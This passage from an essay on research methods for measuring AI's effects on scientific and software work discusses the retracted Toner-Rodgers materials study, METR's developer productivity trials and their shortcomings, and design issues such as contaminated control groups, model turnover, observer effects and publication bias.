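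A purely qualitative study is better when nobody yet knows what to count, or when there are too few laboratories to compare. A trial that randomises 40 self-driving laboratories is impossible in a country that has only three, but an observer could spend several months in each of the three. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a paper by Los Alamos researchers, gives another reason to favour description over statistical tests. It argues that regulators and designers are not currently making a single go-or-no-go decision, so learning how AI changes what people do is more useful to them.

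That argument fits a developer who wants to know why scientists miss a warning, but it fits less well for a university deciding whether to renew a contract for an agent, because the university has to say yes or no. An observer might describe five serious errors in laboratories that use the agent, but the university would also need to know how many there would have been without it. For a new kind of agent, investigators could sensibly spend the first six months observing two or three laboratories and run the randomised trial only if they find a harm worth counting.

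## What can make the findings wrong?

Random assignment and a large sample protect a study against chance and against differences between laboratories. They don't help if someone invents the data, if participants refuse to work without AI, or if the developer replaces the model before the results appear.

### A trial that nobody could confirm

In late 2024, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) claimed to report a trial much like the 40-laboratory one. According to the paper, a large, unnamed US company gave 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool for designing materials, assigning 221 research teams at random to three waves, starting in May 2022. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. The paper also reported that the output of the top researchers nearly doubled while the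 bottom third gained little, and that 82 percent of scientists surveyed said they were less satisfied with their work.

Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student at MIT and the paper's only author. His findings spread quickly. *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* investigation by Dugan and Lahart, reports that congressional testimony cited the paper and that *Nature* highlighted it. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a materials scientist's account, mentions coverage in *The Atlantic*. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a March 2025 Congressional Research Service report among its sources.

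The findings also contradicted what his two best-known mentors believed. The economist David Autor thought AI could narrow income gaps, and Daron Acemoglu doubted that it would make workers much more productive. Supporters' surprise at a result is not evidence that the data exist, though it can make the result seem more trustworthy.

In January 2025, Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote to both economists. He thought the tool sounded too good for its supposed date, and found it odd that a company with such valuable software would keep quiet about it. MIT held a confidential review. On 16 May, it said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and had asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. It did not disclose the outcome of the review, citing student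 privacy.

Elkan knew of only two US materials companies with that many scientists, Corning and 3M. Both told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers. Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that he had used real data from a company, and that he had faked the data-use agreement when the company wanted to pull out. Either way, the paper's numbers can't be relied on.

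### Who could have checked, and when

Companies often share data only if researchers agree not to name them, so the missing name was not suspicious in itself. But someone other than the author can know which company it is without readers being told.

| What needed checking | Who could have checked it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The company ran the experiment | A supervisor or the university's contracts office, by contacting the company | Before the analysis, in early 2024 |
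| A random draw decided the order | A colleague, using the company's dated list of teams from 2022 | Before the first talk, in June 2024 |
| The records are real | A second researcher who received the files directly from the company | Before the paper went online, in November 2024 |

Whoever contacts the company should look up its contact details independently. As Dugan and Lahart report, a United Nations agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered a web address containing Corning's name. Someone with such an address could send emails that seem to come from the company.

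The second researcher can pick records at random and trace each one back to an instrument file or a stored specimen. If one record in ten is invented, a random set of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one invented record. If the whole dataset is invented, checking the first few records should be enough to discover it.

Even without the data, a reader could have found a problem in the paper's table of the three waves. Specialists in metals made up 34 percent of the scientists in two waves and 20 percent in the third. The usual measure of imbalance divides this difference, 0.14, by the standard deviation, which is at most about 0.5 for a yes-or-no characteristic. The result must therefore be at least 0.28, but Toner-Rodgers gives 0.04. An honest author could make that mistake, but a reviewer who noticed it would have had good reason to ask for the data. A reader who compared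 drafts would also have had questions, because the number of teams was 421 in April 2024 and 221 in September.

Investigators can build these checks into a new trial from the start. The independent statistician who draws the order can keep a dated copy of it, and at least two institutions can receive the raw records as they arrive.

### People misjudge how much AI helps them

Even when the data are real, participants' own estimates can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR with 16 experienced software developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a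 code editor with a built-in assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39 percent, and machine learning experts 38 percent.

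The trial was small, and the developers knew their projects unusually well, which probably left less for AI to contribute. But even the lower end of the interval is far from a 20 percent saving. The result supports the earlier doubts about the time savings scientists reported to OpenAI and Google.

People may also save time on work that matters less. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could view public work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Investigators could run the same check on a random sample of respondents instead of only the most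 extreme.

### When participants refuse to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

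METR believes that AI now speeds developers up, but considers these figures unreliable. Some developers would not join the study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, and another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Some developers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

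These gaps probably make AI look less useful than it is. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, supports this. It estimates that AI saved 12 percent of the time on tasks where developers had expected it to help substantially, compared with 6 percent overall. Savings may have been even larger on the tasks that developers held back.

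If scientists withhold some tasks from a study of harm, its estimate could be too low or too high. Suppose they produce 1,000 outputs, and 10 percent contain material errors when they work without AI. For 800 routine outputs, AI raises the error rate to 11 percent. The other 200 are analyses the scientists no longer want to do by hand, and AI raises the error rate for these to 25 percent because the scientists can't check the results. Across all 1,000 outputs, the rate with AI is 13.8 percent. If the scientists withhold those 200 analyses, the study finds 11 percent and misses most of the harm. But if they withhold the tasks AI does most reliably, the study will exaggerate the harm.

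METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers then couldn't hold back particular tasks, but even more people would probably refuse to join. In a laboratory, someone other than the participants could choose tasks from the group's existing work list before the random assignment, and investigators could count every chosen task, finished or not.

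Most studies of harm would do better not to ask people to give up AI. The 40-laboratory trial already avoids this by adding a new agent before anyone depends on it. Investigators can also let everyone use the agent and randomly choose half the laboratories to add a second check of its output. Laboratories can learn from that design how to reduce the harm, though not whether AI does more harm than good.

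METR has also estimated time savings without a control group. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model read 5,305 transcripts from seven staff members and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, and the analyst treats them as a soft upper bound. Epoch AI, a research organisation that used a similar method on code changes, notes that people would not have done some of the work without AI. Transcripts have a similar limit in a study of harm, because they show the AI's errors but not the errors people would have made without it.

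### Control groups that use AI anyway

Some participants agree to work without AI and then use it. Becker and colleagues found three cases in 54 screen recordings, even though the participants knew they were recording their screens. In a laboratory where people have AI on their phones, the rate could be much higher.

Suppose 90 percent of scientists in the AI group use the agent, and 30 percent in the comparison group use something equivalent through private accounts. The difference in use is only 60 percentage points. If using the agent raises the rate of uncaught errors by 5 points, the trial will show a rise of 3:

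5 points × (0.90 − 0.30) = 3 points

If investigators know how common hidden use is, they can divide 3 by 0.6 to recover the 5 points, provided that the private tools do as much harm as the agent. The list experiment described earlier could give them a rough estimate. But the trial would still need nearly three times as many outputs to detect the smaller difference. Promising not to punish private use, as with near-miss reports, takes far fewer resources than collecting those extra outputs.

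### Results that go out of date

The Active Site trial with novices ran in mid-2025, and developers had replaced the models it tested by the time the results appeared in February 2026. In a 15-month laboratory trial, this would happen before the trial ended, so investigators should record which version of the agent produced each output.

Estimates of time saved will probably go out of date quickly because they depend on the model. Findings about how people work, such as the technician's lapsed fan habit, should outlast findings about the model.

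Catch rates measured with one model apply only partly to another, because they depend on the kinds of error a model makes. Investigators can deal with this by recording a separate catch rate for each kind. Suppose a field study measures these rates with an old model. A quick benchmark can then show which errors a new model makes on the same work.

| | Share caught in the field study | Old model's errors | New model's errors |
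|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 95% | 80 | 20 |
| Subtle errors | 30% | 20 | 20 |
| Total errors | | 100 | 40 |
| Expected to go uncaught | | 18 | 15 |

The new model makes 60 percent fewer errors, but the predicted number of uncaught errors falls by only a sixth. This prediction assumes that people check the new model's output as carefully as the old one's. If they trust the new model more, more errors will go uncaught than predicted, so investigators still need to measure periodically what share of errors people catch.

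A standing panel would make those tests much faster. Suppose 30 laboratories agree in advance to take part whenever a major model appears, with recruitment, ethics approval and access to records already in place. Each laboratory uses the new model for two weeks and the old one for two weeks, in random order, and auditors check ten outputs from each period. One trial would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting a rise in material errors from 10 to 15 percent. Three trials combined would have about a 90 percent chance, but the result would be an average across three new models.

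A panel could also correct people's forecasts. In March 2026, the median respondent in METR's survey predicted that a year later AI would multiply the value of their work by 2.5. METR wants to survey the same people again, partly to compare these predictions with what they later report. But panel members may become unusually good at spotting errors, so the organisers should replace some of them every year. Four weeks is also too short to detect lost skill.

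### People who know they are in a study

Participants may change how much they use AI because someone is studying it. Several developers told Becker and colleagues that taking part had sometimes led them to overuse AI. The slowdown did not clearly depend on whether developers said they had used AI as they normally would, but with 16 people, the trial could easily have missed a difference.

Observers can also hide a harm. Suppose 10 percent of outputs contain an uncaught error in laboratories without the agent and 15 percent in laboratories with it, and an observer's presence cuts both rates by a third. If observers visit every laboratory, the rates become 6.7 and 10 percent. The difference shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3.3, but the rate is still one and a half times as high with the agent. If observers visit only the laboratories with the agent, both groups have a rate of 10 percent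 and the results show no harm.

Observers should therefore spend equal time in both groups. Investigators can also measure the effect of being watched by randomly choosing which weeks the observer attends. Auditors can then use ordinary laboratory records to compare the errors in those weeks with the errors in the rest.

### Studies by companies that sell the tools

AI companies have a financial interest in the results, but they also have records that nobody else can see. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), an analyst at METR, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. That conclusion depends on each line of code being as good and concise as before, which outsiders can't check without seeing the code. Kwa adds that some colleagues disagree,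 and that Claude, Anthropic's own model, checked the mathematics but no second person did.

A company can influence a study's result by choosing the task, without falsifying anything. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, tested GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Participants had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, and those with Copilot were 56 percent faster. Becker and colleagues object that most software work is different from this task, and that the models' training data probably included many similar programs. Their own trial also tested different tools and people, so the gap between the two results doesn't prove that the earlier one was biased.

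Ideally, the company supplies the tool and the logs, and an outside team chooses the tasks, outcomes and comparison and publishes them before the study starts. The outside team's work also needs checking, even when no company funds it. Toner-Rodgers's paper acknowledged a university fund and a government fellowship, but no company money.

### Harms counted without benefits

A study that measures only harm can make a useful tool seem dangerous. Suppose a laboratory has 200 uncaught errors a year, then adopts an agent that introduces 30 new ones but catches 45 that people would have missed. The total falls to 185, but an investigator who counts only errors traced to the agent will report 30 harms and no benefit.

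The remedy is to count all uncaught errors in both groups, whatever their source. But a laboratory can have fewer errors and still be worse off, for example if the 45 errors were mislabelled graphs and the 30 new ones are wrong drug doses. This is another reason to keep separate totals for different kinds of damage. Investigators should also measure benefits as carefully as harms.

### Striking results and quiet ones

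Unpublished null results can also distort the evidence on harm, especially when studies are small. The trial in the previous section, with ten laboratories in each group, had about a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise in errors from 10 to 15 percent. The observed rise would have to be at least 9 percentage points to be statistically significant. If many teams ran this trial and published only significant results, the published rises would average about 11.5 points, more than twice the true rise of 5 points.

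Some journals solve this by accepting a study based on its question and design, before anyone knows the results. Where that isn't possible, investigators can register the study publicly and commit to publishing every main outcome by a fixed date. Universities and companies should do the same for smaller internal trials, which outsiders may otherwise never hear about.

METR's second experiment is a good example of what to publish when a study goes wrong. METR released the data and explained why it did not trust its own estimates, which showed an apparent speed-up. Other teams can now avoid spending months on a design that participants will no longer accept.
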